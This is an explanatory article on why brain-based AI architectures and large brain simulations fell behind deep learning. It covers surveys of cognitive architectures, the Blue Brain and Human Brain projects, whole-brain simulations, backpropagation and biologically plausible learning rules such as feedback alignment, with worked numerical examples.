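# Why biologically grounded AI architectures fell behind deep learning

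## Brain-based architectures, deep learning and the gap between them

A biologically grounded architecture is an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose designers choose its parts and connections to match known neurons, circuits or brain regions. Researchers have worked on such systems since at least the 1970s. Some wanted to explain how nervous tissue produces thought, and others expected a machine organised like a brain to develop the abilities of one. The AI systems that became broadly capable are instead deep neural networks, large stacks of very simple computing units that owe most of their abilities to a general training procedure and enormous amounts of data. There are at least five possible explanations for why the brain-based designs fell behind. The answer bears on whether a closer imitation of the brain could still lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that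 can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.

### Cognitive architectures and biological fidelity

Most biologically grounded systems belong to a wider family called cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is a working program that fixes the basic components of a mind, such as memory, perception and a way of choosing actions, and uses the same components for many tasks. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016), which counted them more broadly than earlier surveys had, estimated that around three hundred exist. Its final version examines 84, nearly all with a working implementation, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed publications. Of these, 49 were still in development in 2017. The average project was about 15 years old.

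Only some of the 84 designs in the survey model biological neurons directly. The survey also includes Soar and ACT-R, two long-running programs that reason largely with if-then rules over symbols, and its largest group is hybrids that mix symbols with numerical methods. It leaves out large brain simulations, which Kotseruba and Tsotsos considered too low-level to map onto the abilities they were comparing.

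Even these systems differ greatly in biological fidelity, that is, in how closely they reproduce measured properties of nervous tissue. Six examples, from the least faithful to the most:

- LIDA, which Franklin, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2007) presented as an implementation of a psychological theory of consciousness, sits at the abstract end, since Franklin, in *The Mind According to LIDA*, looks for answers "not in terms of neurons or cell assemblies" but in models of the whole mind.
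- Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM) takes the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, as its template and learns to predict what comes next in a stream of data.
- Adaptive resonance theory (ART) models circuits in which incoming features meet a learned expectation, and, as *Acetylcholine Neuromodulation in Normal and Abnormal Learning and Memory* explains, a good enough match makes the two reinforce each other and so triggers learning.
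- Leabra, which O'Reilly, Hazy and Herd (2015), in *The Leabra Cognitive Architecture*, describe, simulates the cortex, the hippocampus and several other regions but includes only as much detail as its developers need to explain function.
- Eliasmith (2012), in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, presented Spaun, a spiking neural network (one whose units communicate by brief timed pulses) with 2.5 million neurons divided among named brain areas.
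- Biophysical simulations such as the Blue Brain Project go furthest, reproducing the spatial structure and connection statistics of about a million neurons in cortical tissue.

Only the first and last places in this ranking are secure. HTM is faithful to the layout of the cortex, ART to the feedback within circuits, and Leabra to the division of labour among regions, so these three could reasonably be ranked in a different order. LIDA only loosely meets the definition of a biologically grounded architecture, because it starts from a theory of psychological functions.

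### Deep learning and the problem of credit assignment

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit holds a number, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in data (such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture), the middle layers transform it, and the last layer gives the answer. Deep learning uses networks with many layers and sets their weights by training. In *Deep Learning for AI*, the lecture that followed their 2018 Turing Award, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe this training as following the gradient of an objective function, a single score for how well the network performs.

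Suppose the score measures error, so lower is better. The gradient lists, for each weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats this many times using new examples. Researchers call training "end to end" when they use one score to adjust every layer, from raw input to final answer, and set no intermediate stage by hand.

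Obtaining the sensitivities is the hard part. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) gives the example of a network that must tell pictures of hot dogs from other pictures. The network has 10,000 input units for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, then a few layers of several thousand units, and finally two output units for "hot dog" and "not hot dog". Before training, it may well answer "hot dog" to a picture of a piano. The error at the output units is easy to measure, but any of the tens of millions of connections beneath them may have contributed to it. Working out how much each one contributed is the credit assignment problem.

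One way to find how much each connection contributes to a network's error is to nudge its weight and run the whole network again, which takes one run per connection. Backpropagation gets the same information from one backward sweep. It starts with the errors of the output units and calculates how much each connection leading into them contributed. It then passes error signals to the layer below and repeats the calculation until it reaches the input.

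That sweep draws on information from the whole network. A local learning rule changes a connection using only the signals available at that connection. Hebbian learning, the classic example, strengthens a connection when the units at both its ends are active together. Local rules appeal to people who model the brain because a synapse has no obvious way to receive the result of a calculation many layers away. The drawback is that a purely Hebbian connection gets no information about whether the network's final answer was right.

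David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 how backpropagation could train networks with layers between input and output. Practical success came much later, when a deep network won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand classes of object. According to Bengio and colleagues, the network almost halved the error rate, and it depended on more than a million labelled training images and efficient use of several graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once). Today's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, still learn by backpropagation. The dominant design is the transformer, a network whose layers select which parts of the input to combine. Language models of this kind begin by learning to predict words in very large collections of text.

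### How large the gap is

Spaun is the most useful brain-based case because one unmodified model performed eight different tasks. Its input is a sequence of 28-by-28-pixel images, each showing one character, and it answers by drawing with a simulated arm. It can copy a digit in the original handwriting, recognise digits, repeat a list, count, answer questions about the order of a list, learn which of three choices gives the most reward, and complete two kinds of pattern. Eliasmith reports that it recognised 94% of unseen digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwriting. The paper gives human accuracy as about 98%, but that figure comes from a study of a different collection, the US Postal Service's. On a digit version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that involves inferring a rule to complete a pattern, Spaun reached an adjusted success rate of 88%, compared with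 89% for people on comparable items of the original test.

Spaun cannot learn a completely new task, and its concepts hardly extend beyond the digits from 0 to 9.

Other brain-based systems did well within similar limits. O'Reilly and colleagues report that a Leabra vision model covering 100 object categories correctly recognised new objects from those categories more than 90% of the time. A larger Leabra model simulated human behaviour on a series of reasoning tasks that take people about an hour. A few designs reached industry. HTM became the basis of a commercial program for analysing computer systems, and Boeing had a system that used a hierarchy of ART networks to retrieve parts designs. But Kotseruba and Tsotsos concluded that none of the 84 architectures they reviewed came close to demonstrating even the restricted set of abilities they had examined. Most architectures needed a separate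 model, new parameters or a new knowledge base for every new task, though Kotseruba and Tsotsos named the framework behind Spaun as one of the rare exceptions.

Frontier models in late 2026 score highly on tests that Spaun could not attempt. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a test of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The model achieved this score with the foundation's standard test software, and scored 99.9% with software that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the same model scored 97.6% on the 43 problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

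Most of this difference does not show up in scores on shared tasks. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*, notes that the best language models match people on Raven's matrices and other puzzles about abstract relations. Spaun had roughly matched people on a digit version of the matrices twelve years earlier. But the language models belong to a class of systems that also achieves top scores on medical and law examinations and writes prose that readers often cannot tell from a person's. The brain-based systems had a narrower range and no way to extend it without a designer.

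Proponents of brain-based architectures claim an advantage over deep learning in avoiding catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites what it learned before when it learns something new. Grossberg (2020), in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, counts this problem against deep learning. *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* presents ART, which dates from 1976, as the solution, with feedback from learned categories protecting old memories during new learning. The claim comes from ART's originator. A system could also avoid catastrophic forgetting and still do very little.

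### Why the comparison is imperfect

Many brain models had a different purpose from frontier models. Eliasmith's team wanted to propose a single set of neural mechanisms that could perform many tasks, and it judged Spaun partly by its resemblance to people. When Spaun repeats a list, it recalls the first and last digits better than those in the middle, as people do. Spaun's builders count the forgotten digits as evidence in the model's favour, though an engineer would count them as errors. In one comparison with people, 17 of 22 human averages fell within the 95% confidence interval of 40 instances of the model.

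Across the field, more than a third of the 900 or so applications that Kotseruba and Tsotsos collected replicate psychological and brain-imaging experiments. The Leabra project's website, *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes the aim as a "golden middle" between computational effectiveness, accuracy about cognition and accuracy about neurobiology. A team with those aims will sometimes give up performance to stay accurate about cognition and neurobiology.

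The dates differ as well. Comparing a model from 2012 with one from 2026 mixes the effect of design with that of fourteen years of better hardware and greater spending. Differences in aims and dates explain some of the gap, but not all of it. The gap was already visible in 2012, when Spaun learned to read ten digits and the ImageNet winner sorted photographs into a thousand classes. Kotseruba and Tsotsos, writing well before the current models, also found a significant gap between cognitive architectures and specialised AI, citing image classification, face recognition and simple video games. Some brain-based projects were also robot controllers and pattern-recognition programs that their builders needed to work, so a different purpose doesn't explain why they fell behind.

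### What counts as brain-based

Whether brain-based AI lost depends on what counts as brain-based. Bengio and colleagues divide AI into a logic-inspired paradigm, based on rules for manipulating symbols, and a brain-inspired paradigm, based on adjusting connections between artificial neurons. They place deep learning in the second. The history supports this grouping. Millière recounts that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts introduced a simplified mathematical model of the neuron in 1943, and that Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron showed that a network of such units could learn to classify patterns. Convolution, the search for the same small feature at every position in an image, also has roots in neuroscience. By this definition, brain-based AI won out over hand-written symbolic programs.

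MIT Technology Review points out that backpropagation did not come from studying the brain, and that most of the big later advances were technical improvements from mathematics and engineering. O'Reilly and colleagues regard Leabra, a brain-based architecture, as a natural development of the neural network models of the late 1980s and 1990s, from which deep learning also descends.

Biologically grounded architectures can be distinguished from deep learning by what their designers refuse to change. Designers of biologically grounded architectures keep the match to known neurons, circuits or regions even where another arrangement might perform better, while deep learning researchers keep only what improves performance, whether or not it came from biology. By this criterion, convolutional networks belong to deep learning, although they were inspired by biology. Leabra and Spaun count as biologically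 grounded, even though Spaun's builders set its connection weights with an efficient optimisation method instead of the brain-like learning rule they had available. A much narrower definition that included only biophysical simulations would leave little to explain. Eliasmith observes that earlier large simulations of spiking neurons had not shown how their activity leads to a variety of specific behaviours, so they were hardly competing with deep learning.

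### Five proposed causes

Drawing the line there leaves a real gap between brain-based architectures and deep learning, and the proposed explanations for it can be true together. The history of backpropagation is a reason not to rely on only one. The method was published in 1986, but computers weren't powerful enough for it to fulfill its promise until 2012, so a working learning rule was not enough even for deep learning.

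Some brain-based systems could learn from errors. Leabra combines Hebbian learning with an error-driven rule that needs only local signals. *Generalization in interactive networks* reports simulations of networks whose layers influence each other in both directions. These networks handled new cases well once the model included Hebbian learning and inhibitory competition, in which active units suppress their rivals. These results do not show how well the rule would work in a very large network, but they do rule out the simplest explanation for the gap, that brain-based designers had no error-driven learning at all.

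Telling the explanations apart requires cases where one factor changes while the others stay roughly fixed. For example, adding gradient training to a brain-based design should close most of the gap if the missing learning rule was the main cause, but much less of it if the main cause was hand design and people still decide what each module does. The table gives the prediction for each cause.

| Proposed cause | How it would produce the gap | What it predicts |
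|---|---|---|
| No adequate learning rule | Local rules could not assign credit through many layers, so additional layers brought little benefit. | Gradient training closes most of the gap for a brain-based design. Brain-plausible rules that assign credit almost as well as backpropagation perform almost as well on hard tasks. |
| Too much hand design | Designers fixed the role of each module, and the system could do only what they had foreseen. | Performance rises as learning replaces fixed modules. Built-in structure helps most when data are scarce, and its benefit fades as data grow. |
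| Too little computing power and data | Brain-based systems never trained at the scale at which deep networks became capable. | With equal computing power and data, the two kinds of system perform about equally. Deep networks held to the older budgets lose most of their lead. |
| Biological detail as an end in itself | Effort and computing time went into features of nervous tissue that do not affect what a system can do. | More detail improves the fit to brain recordings and leaves task performance unchanged. Removing detail costs little. |
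| Small and separate research communities | Few people tried few variants, without the shared tests and tools that let one group build on another's work. | The gap is narrowest where brain modellers shared benchmarks and software with machine learning. More researchers and common tests bring quick gains without any new principle. |

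## Large brain simulations and the pursuit of biological detail

Large brain simulations are the clearest examples of biological detail pursued for its own sake, and they contain far more of it than other brain-based systems. Since 2005, several teams have used some of the world's biggest computers to simulate pieces of cortex, then a whole mouse cortex, and by 2026 a network with as many neurons as a human brain. Their builders did not design them to perform tasks, and none has shown skills close to those of Spaun, which has only 2.5 million neurons.

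### How a biophysical simulation works

The best-known example comes from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, simulated a block of rat cortex with a volume of about 0.3 cubic millimetres. They built and ran it in five steps:

1. They collected cell shapes. They recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of tissue from two-week-old rats, and traced 1,009 of them as three-dimensional branching trees. They sorted the shapes into 55 types.
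2. They filled the block with cells. Software copied the traced neurons with small random variations and placed about 31,000 of them, following the densities measured in each layer of the cortex.
3. They added connections. The actual wiring was unknown, so an algorithm considered the points where the branches of two cells came close and kept only as many synapses as measured statistics allowed, about 37 million in all.
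4. They gave the cells ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms cross a neuron's membrane. The models use up to 13 kinds. An optimisation program adjusted the channels until each model cell responded to an injected current much as a recorded cell had.
5. A supercomputer calculated how the voltage changed over time in every part of every cell.

The last step solves a very large set of differential equations. The program divides each neuron into short compartments, and the standard equation for one compartment is:

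C · dV/dt = −Σ gₖ (V − Eₖ) + I_neighbours + I_synapses

V is the voltage across the membrane, and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. For each kind of channel k, gₖ measures how easily current flows through the open channels, and Eₖ is the voltage at which that current stops. The last two terms are the currents arriving from neighboring compartments and from synapses. A neuron can fire because some gₖ values depend on V. As the voltage rises, more channels open, charge flows in, and the voltage rises further.

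The computer calculates dV/dt for every compartment, uses it to update the voltages over a small fraction of a millisecond, and repeats. When a spike occurs at the base of a neuron's axon (its output fibre), the program passes it to the receiving synapses after a delay that depends on the axon's length. The output is a record of voltages and spike times. Researchers often show the spike times in a raster plot, with one row per neuron and a dot for every spike.

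Many large simulations replace the branching cell with a "point neuron", which has no shape. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a common choice, has a single voltage that rises with incoming pulses, drains back towards its resting level, and resets after reaching a threshold. It needs far less computation than a branching model, so the same machine can simulate many more neurons.

None of the five steps sets a task for the tissue or changes the synapses based on task performance. Step 4 includes some optimisation, but its score measures how closely a model cell resembles a recorded one. Markram and colleagues also tested whether individual neurons responded differently to two inputs at different places. Many could distinguish inputs 150 micrometres apart, and a few could distinguish inputs 50 micrometres apart. The team measured this ability but did not train the network to improve it.

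Good practice in brain simulation was almost the reverse of that in deep learning, where researchers train a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters until its results improve. When Markram and colleagues compared their model with experiments on living animals, they left every parameter unchanged, a strategy they called "zero tweak", because adjusting the model to fit would have weakened the test.

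### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The Swiss government funded the Blue Brain Project, which ran from 2005 to the end of 2024 at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) under the neuroscientist Henry Markram. It aimed to establish simulation as a way of studying the brain, alongside experiment and theory. According to its *Press Resources*, the project employed more than 350 people over its lifetime, modelled 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses, and published over 280 papers and preprints.

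The 2015 simulation did produce new science. With the calcium concentration that experimenters normally use in a dish, the virtual tissue fired in slow, synchronised bursts. When the team lowered calcium to roughly the level in a living brain, the bursts gave way to irregular firing. The team then recorded from real brain slices under both conditions and found the same change. The model also implied that a dozen published counts of cell density were too low, which new measurements confirmed. But the model left out glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and chemical modulation. It also left out plasticity, the changing of synapses with experience, so it could not learn from its input.

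In *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, the Blue Brain Project defined "mission accomplished" as overcoming most of the obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically. The project could meet this standard even if its models could not find food or recognise an object.

Markram had promised the public much more. *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) recounts his talk at TEDGlobal in Oxford in July 2009, where he said that a computer simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years. He added that if it succeeded, a hologram would talk to the audience. Ten years later there was no such simulation.

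The Human Brain Project, which Markram helped to found, started in October 2013 with European Union support. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* describes its goal as understanding the human brain by modelling it in a computer. In July 2014, more than 250 neuroscientists threatened to boycott the project, then priced at €1.2 billion, according to press reports from the time reprinted in Mind Matters (2020). Peter Dayan, who directed a computational neuroscience unit at University College London, called the aim of building a larger simulation of the human brain "radically premature".

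A review panel then demanded reform. The World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that the project overhauled its management and began to refocus on computational tools and models for other neuroscientists.

By the time it closed in September 2023, the Human Brain Project had cost €607 million including partners' contributions, about half the sum in the early headlines. Its *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* counts 155 institutions in 19 countries and 3,137 publications. Technology Networks' *Human Brain Project Reaches a Successful Conclusion* lists over 160 free digital tools and EBRAINS, an open research infrastructure that continued after the project ended. Only part of the money went to brain simulation, since it also paid for work on brain mapping, medicine and robotics. The project did not produce the simulation Markram had described in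 2009.

### Simulations at the scale of whole brains

IBM had a more direct interest in building machines. Its simulations were part of SyNAPSE (Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to develop computing hardware that works more like a brain. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper on a later simulation platform, reports that IBM's models grew from 8 million neurons, which IBM called mouse scale, to 58 million for a rat and 1.6 billion for a cat. Simulating one second of activity in the largest model took about 643 seconds when neurons fired an average of one spike per second, and proportionally longer at higher rates.

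The cat-scale simulation won the Gordon Bell Prize for supercomputing in November 2009, and Markram attacked it within days. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* quotes his letter to IBM's chief technology officer, in which he wrote that the model was "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity". The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as 'Hoax' by Rival Scientist* (2009) reports his main technical objection, that IBM had used point neurons with trivial synapses and no branches or detailed ion channels. Dharmendra Modha, who led the IBM team, had already conceded that the simulation did not match a cat's brain in function.

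Markram was right that simulating as many neurons as a cat has does not reproduce a cat's brain. But he proposed adding more anatomical detail, and his own far more detailed simulated tissue could not do what a cat does either. *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours* (2010) identifies the central question in the dispute as what it means to model a cat brain. Both men answered by describing what the model contained. Another possible answer is that the model should control something that behaves like a cat, a standard neither project met.

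The Japanese and German team behind the K computer simulation made a more modest claim. RIKEN (2013), the Japanese research institute, announced a network of 1.73 billion neurons, about 2% of the number in a human brain. The advance was mainly in new data structures for NEST, an open-source simulation program. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes on 82,944 processors. *Digital Twin Brain* gives almost the same speed for a slightly larger run on the K computer, at 2,482 seconds per simulated second. At that rate, simulating a day of activity would take the entire machine more than six years.

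In 2025, researchers used Fugaku, the K computer's successor, to simulate a smaller brain in more detail. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of the whole mouse cortex with 86 connected regions and almost ten million neurons, each modelled as a branching tree of compartments. The institute supplied data on cells and connections, and a Japanese team led by Tadashi Yamazaki wrote the simulator. The researchers intend to use the model for virtual experiments on epilepsy, Alzheimer's disease and brain rhythms. The published animation shows the cortex at rest.

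A blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), puts the speed at about 32 seconds of computing time per simulated second. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that a model can run successfully and still have gaps or errors in its biology. He thought simulations on the scale of a monkey brain were now technically feasible, but that making them realistic would take much more experimental data.

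The largest successor so far is *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026), which simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the numbers in a human brain, on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The researchers used scans of brain tissue to decide how many neurons to put in each small region and how strongly to connect the regions. The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units, with synaptic strengths drawn at random from a bell curve. The reported output is two raster plots for 5,638 neurons in one area of the cortex, one imitating epilepsy and the other a healthy brain.

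| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM "cat scale", 2009 | 1.6 billion | about 10 trillion | 147,456 processors | *Digital Twin Brain*; synapses from the title of IBM's paper |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | RIKEN |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | Feng and colleagues |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | Feng and colleagues |
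| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | Feng and colleagues |

CerebroSim's synapses contain little information because they are random and never change, so the program does not have to store them. It can regenerate each neuron's synapses from a random seed whenever that neuron fires, which helped cut memory use to 22% of the usual amount in a test on part of the brain. This would not work for a trained network, because its weights hold what it has learned and cannot be regenerated from a random seed.

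### The charge that fidelity became its own goal

Critics argue that projects of this kind treated realism as the goal and expected function to follow. Chris Eliasmith and Oliver Trujillo made this argument in *The use and abuse of large-scale brain models* (2014). They accepted that large models could be valuable, provided that the models were closely tied to behaviour and that their builders could vary the amount of detail to find out which details matter. Eliasmith was not a neutral judge, because he had built Spaun, a rival kind of model that was closely tied to behaviour.

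The simulations mostly fail the first condition, but they do better on the second than the criticism suggests. Markram and colleagues switched off layers and cell types one by one in their virtual tissue, and found that blocking the upper layers made firing more synchronised, while blocking the deeper layers had the opposite effect. Experiments like these can show which parts affect the network's rhythm, but not which parts an animal needs for seeing or remembering, since the model does neither.

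Some of the builders seem to value detail for its own sake. "God is in the details," Yamazaki said of the Fugaku simulation, adding that he therefore believed in biophysically detailed models. Other neuroscientists doubted that size would help them. Futurism's *Oversold Science* quotes Anne Churchland, then at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, as saying that she could do her work with models of hundreds of thousands of neurons and that it wasn't clear what 70 billion would add.

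A full simulation might still be worth having if scientists could learn how it worked by studying it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this idea in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They used a complete wiring map to simulate the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors that was used in early home computers and game consoles. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and applied standard neuroscience methods, such as analysing the wiring, looking for correlations between transistors and removing parts to see what failed.

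When Jonas and Kording removed transistors from a chip one at a time, some removals stopped every game and others stopped only one. The transistors carry out general operations, such as steps in addition, that some games need and others do not. A neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might wrongly conclude that some cells were specialised for Donkey Kong. The researchers' other analyses also found real patterns in the data without revealing how the chip processes information. A lack of data was not the problem, because they had a complete wiring map and could record every transistor.

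Jonas and Kording's study counts against the idea that detailed data will explain a brain without a theory of what its parts are for. It does not show that a faithful copy must be useless, since their simulated chip ran the games without any training. But that copy was complete, and it had the games' software. In a brain, much of what corresponds to software lies in the strengths of individual synapses, which are shaped by development and a lifetime of learning. Nobody has measured those strengths one by one, so large brain simulations draw them from statistical distributions. This is like wiring the simulated chip at random, with the right number of connections per transistor, and expecting it to run Donkey Kong.

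### The scientific and medical aims

Defenders can reply that most of these projects never tried to build a capable machine. The European Commission says that the burden of brain disorders, which affect an estimated 165 million Europeans, motivated the Human Brain Project. It also credits the project with helping to develop a technology that restores some sight to blind people. CerebroSim and the Fugaku model are also meant for disease research. A model of an epileptic cortex succeeds if it helps to explain seizures, even if it can't recognise photographs.

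This reply is right about most of the scientific work, and it changes which results should count as failures. Blue Brain's calcium prediction was a success by the standards of neuroscience, and NEST and EBRAINS gave other researchers tools they could use. But the disappointment of 2019 was a failure to meet a promise that Markram himself had made. A simulated brain that could send a hologram to talk to an audience would need to understand language, and his talk had also raised the prospect of understanding perception.

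The reply is less convincing for SyNAPSE, because IBM and DARPA wanted new computers and the comparison with a cat encouraged the public to think of what cats can do. But the simulation was only meant as a step towards chips that imitate neurons.

### Detail without learning, and learning without detail

There is little sign that the pursuit of biological detail held back the brain-based systems that people were building to be capable. HTM, ART and Leabra left out nearly all the detail in the large brain simulations and fell behind anyway. The Human Brain Project's critics in 2014 were neuroscientists with other priorities for neuroscience, so if they had won, the money would probably have gone to different brain research. The pursuit of detail explains the simulations' own lack of ability well, but it explains much less well why the rest of the field fell behind.

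CerebroSim and Spaun both use leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and CerebroSim has about 34,000 times as many. However, CerebroSim's connection weights are random, whereas Spaun's builders calculated weights that made each group of neurons carry out a particular function. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it gives a rough idea of what CerebroSim was missing. Adding neurons or ion channels probably couldn't make up for weights that nobody has set for any purpose.

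Letting the synapses change would not be enough either. In IBM's cat-scale model, synapses changed with the timing of spikes, but this local learning rule was not tied to any result the network was supposed to achieve, and the model learned no useful skill.

These projects leave open whether biological detail would help a network that also learned from its errors. Branching neurons or realistic signal delays might make learning easier, or they might only add computing time. To find out, researchers would have to train detailed and simplified versions of the same network on the same task, and some have begun to do this with wiring taken from real brains. Researchers also haven't tested an exact copy of an adult brain with its learned synapses intact.

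The main obstacle to adding learning to a whole-brain simulation is that too little is known about the biology. Feng and colleagues had enough computing power for 100 trillion synapses but kept them all fixed because, they explain, the biological evidence is too weak to set the parameters of plasticity across an entire brain. A faster supercomputer would not solve this problem. Researchers would first have to discover how synapses change when the brain learns, or find another learning rule that works in a network built like a brain.

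## Why learning in many layers is hard for a brain-like network

In a network built like a brain, the early synapses are the hardest to train, because the right change to each one depends on the strengths of all the connections between it and the output. The first proposed explanation for the gap is that brain-based models had no learning rule that could take those strengths into account.

### Backpropagation with two weights

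The smallest network that shows the problem has one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y:

h = w₁ · x
y = w₂ · h

Suppose that x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −2, and that the correct output, or target t, is 1. Then h = 0.5 and y = −1, so the error y − t is −2. The usual score to minimise is L = ½(y − t)². The chain rule of calculus gives its gradient, starting at the output and working backwards:

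∂L/∂y = y − t = −2
∂L/∂w₂ = (y − t) · h = −2 × 0.5 = −1
∂L/∂h = (y − t) · w₂ = −2 × −2 = +4
∂L/∂w₁ = (y − t) · w₂ · x = +4

Gradient descent multiplies each gradient by a small learning rate, η, and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight. With η = 0.1, w₁ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, w₂ rises from −2 to −1.9, and the output improves from −1 to −0.19. If the steps are very small, the network reaches the target at w₁ = −0.5 and w₂ = −2.

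The first weight, w₁, has to fall because the second, w₂, is negative. If w₂ were positive and the output still too low, w₁ would have to rise. So the information available at the first connection, its input and the hidden unit's activity, is not enough to determine which way w₁ should change.

Larger networks repeat the same calculation layer by layer. In the notation of a review by Whittington and Bogacz (2019), in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, with the sign of the error reversed to match the example, it is:

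δₗ = f′(aₗ) · Wₗᵀ δₗ₊₁
ΔWₗ = −η · δₗ₊₁ hₗᵀ

Here δₗ lists the error terms of the units in layer l, hₗ lists their activities, and Wₗ holds the weights from that layer to the next. The raised T means the calculation uses the same weights in the reverse direction. The factor f′(aₗ), which is 1 in the example, is how steeply each unit responds to its total input.

A Hebbian rule changes the first weight by Δw₁ = η · x · h. Both activities are positive, so w₁ rises to 0.55 and the output moves further from the target, to −1.1. If the target had been −2, the same change would have improved the output.

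Brains also have chemical signals such as dopamine, which could broadcast one score for success or failure to a large group of neurons. A neuron could then vary its activity at random and keep the changes that were followed by a better score. But every other neuron is varying too, so one neuron's effect on the score gets harder to pick out as the network grows, and learning slows down badly.

### The objections from neuroscience

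Francis Crick, who had moved from molecular biology to neuroscience, was an early critic. In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (Crick, 1989), he called most of the new networks "unrealistic in important respects". Neuroscientists have since raised several objections to backpropagation.

The best-known problem is weight transport, a name that comes from Stephen Grossberg, the originator of ART. In the example, the hidden unit's error term is −2 multiplied by w₂. In a brain, w₂ would be the strength of a synapse at the far end of the hidden neuron's axon, and information would have to travel back along the axon to reach the synapses that need it. Chemicals do move in that direction, but Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, note that this movement is orders of magnitude slower than neural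 activity. A separate set of feedback connections would be fast enough, but each would need the same strength as its forward partner. Two-way connections are more common in the cortex than chance would predict, but they are not always present.

Errors can also be positive or negative, but a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes, so it can't directly transmit an error of −2. It might instead signal errors as rises and falls around a baseline rate, but learning then depends heavily on that baseline. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, simulated a cortical circuit with separate neurons for errors. They found that even small random shifts in those neurons' output stopped the network from learning, because the shifts reversed the sign of some errors. Comparable variation in the other neurons did little harm.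 Max and colleagues list signed errors among the problems their model does not solve.

Ordinary backpropagation also runs in two separate phases. The network computes its answer, then stops and runs a different calculation backwards. It isn't obvious what would switch a brain between the two. The backward phase needs stored activity from the forward pass. The update to w₂ uses the forward value h = 0.5, but feedback may have changed the hidden neuron's activity by then.

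Learning may depend more on stored activity than on matched weights. In *Investigating the Scalability and Biological Plausibility of the Activation Relaxation Algorithm*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) studied a method in which each unit's activity gradually turns into its error term. The method still worked when they replaced the copied weights with learned ones and left out the slopes f′. But performance collapsed when they used each unit's current activity in the weight update instead of the stored value. They suggest that a short-lived chemical trace at the synapse, or a separate compartment of the neuron, could hold the value long enough.

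Spikes look like less of an obstacle than they once did. *Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, 2020) treats a train of spikes as a noisy reading of a firing rate, and gradient descent tolerates a lot of noise as long as it is unbiased.

### Sending errors through the wrong weights

Feedback alignment, which Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues introduced, drops the requirement that the backward weights match the forward ones. It sends the output error e = y − t back through fixed random weights B, so the first layer changes by:

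ΔW₁ = −η · B e xᵀ

The output layer learns as in backpropagation. Suppose that B in the two-weight example is +1. The hidden unit then receives 1 × −2 = −2 where backpropagation would have delivered +4, so w₁ rises, which is the wrong direction. The network recovers anyway. Both weights change in proportion to the output error, with Δw₂ equal to w₁ · Δw₁, so with very small steps w₂ always equals ½w₁² − 2.125. The whole path follows from that:

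| Point on the path | w₁ | w₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| Worst output | 1.19 | −1.42 | −1.69 |
| w₂ changes sign | 2.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target reached | 2.27 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

At first, the growing w₁ multiplies a negative w₂ and drives the output down. But w₂ is also rising, and it rises faster as the hidden activity grows. After the output reaches its lowest point, the rise in w₂ pushes it up more than the growth in w₁ pushes it down. Once w₂ is positive, the feedback weight of +1 has the right sign, because the forward weight has changed to match it. Lillicrap and colleagues describe the same process in large networks, where information about B passes into the first layer of weights and from there into the next.

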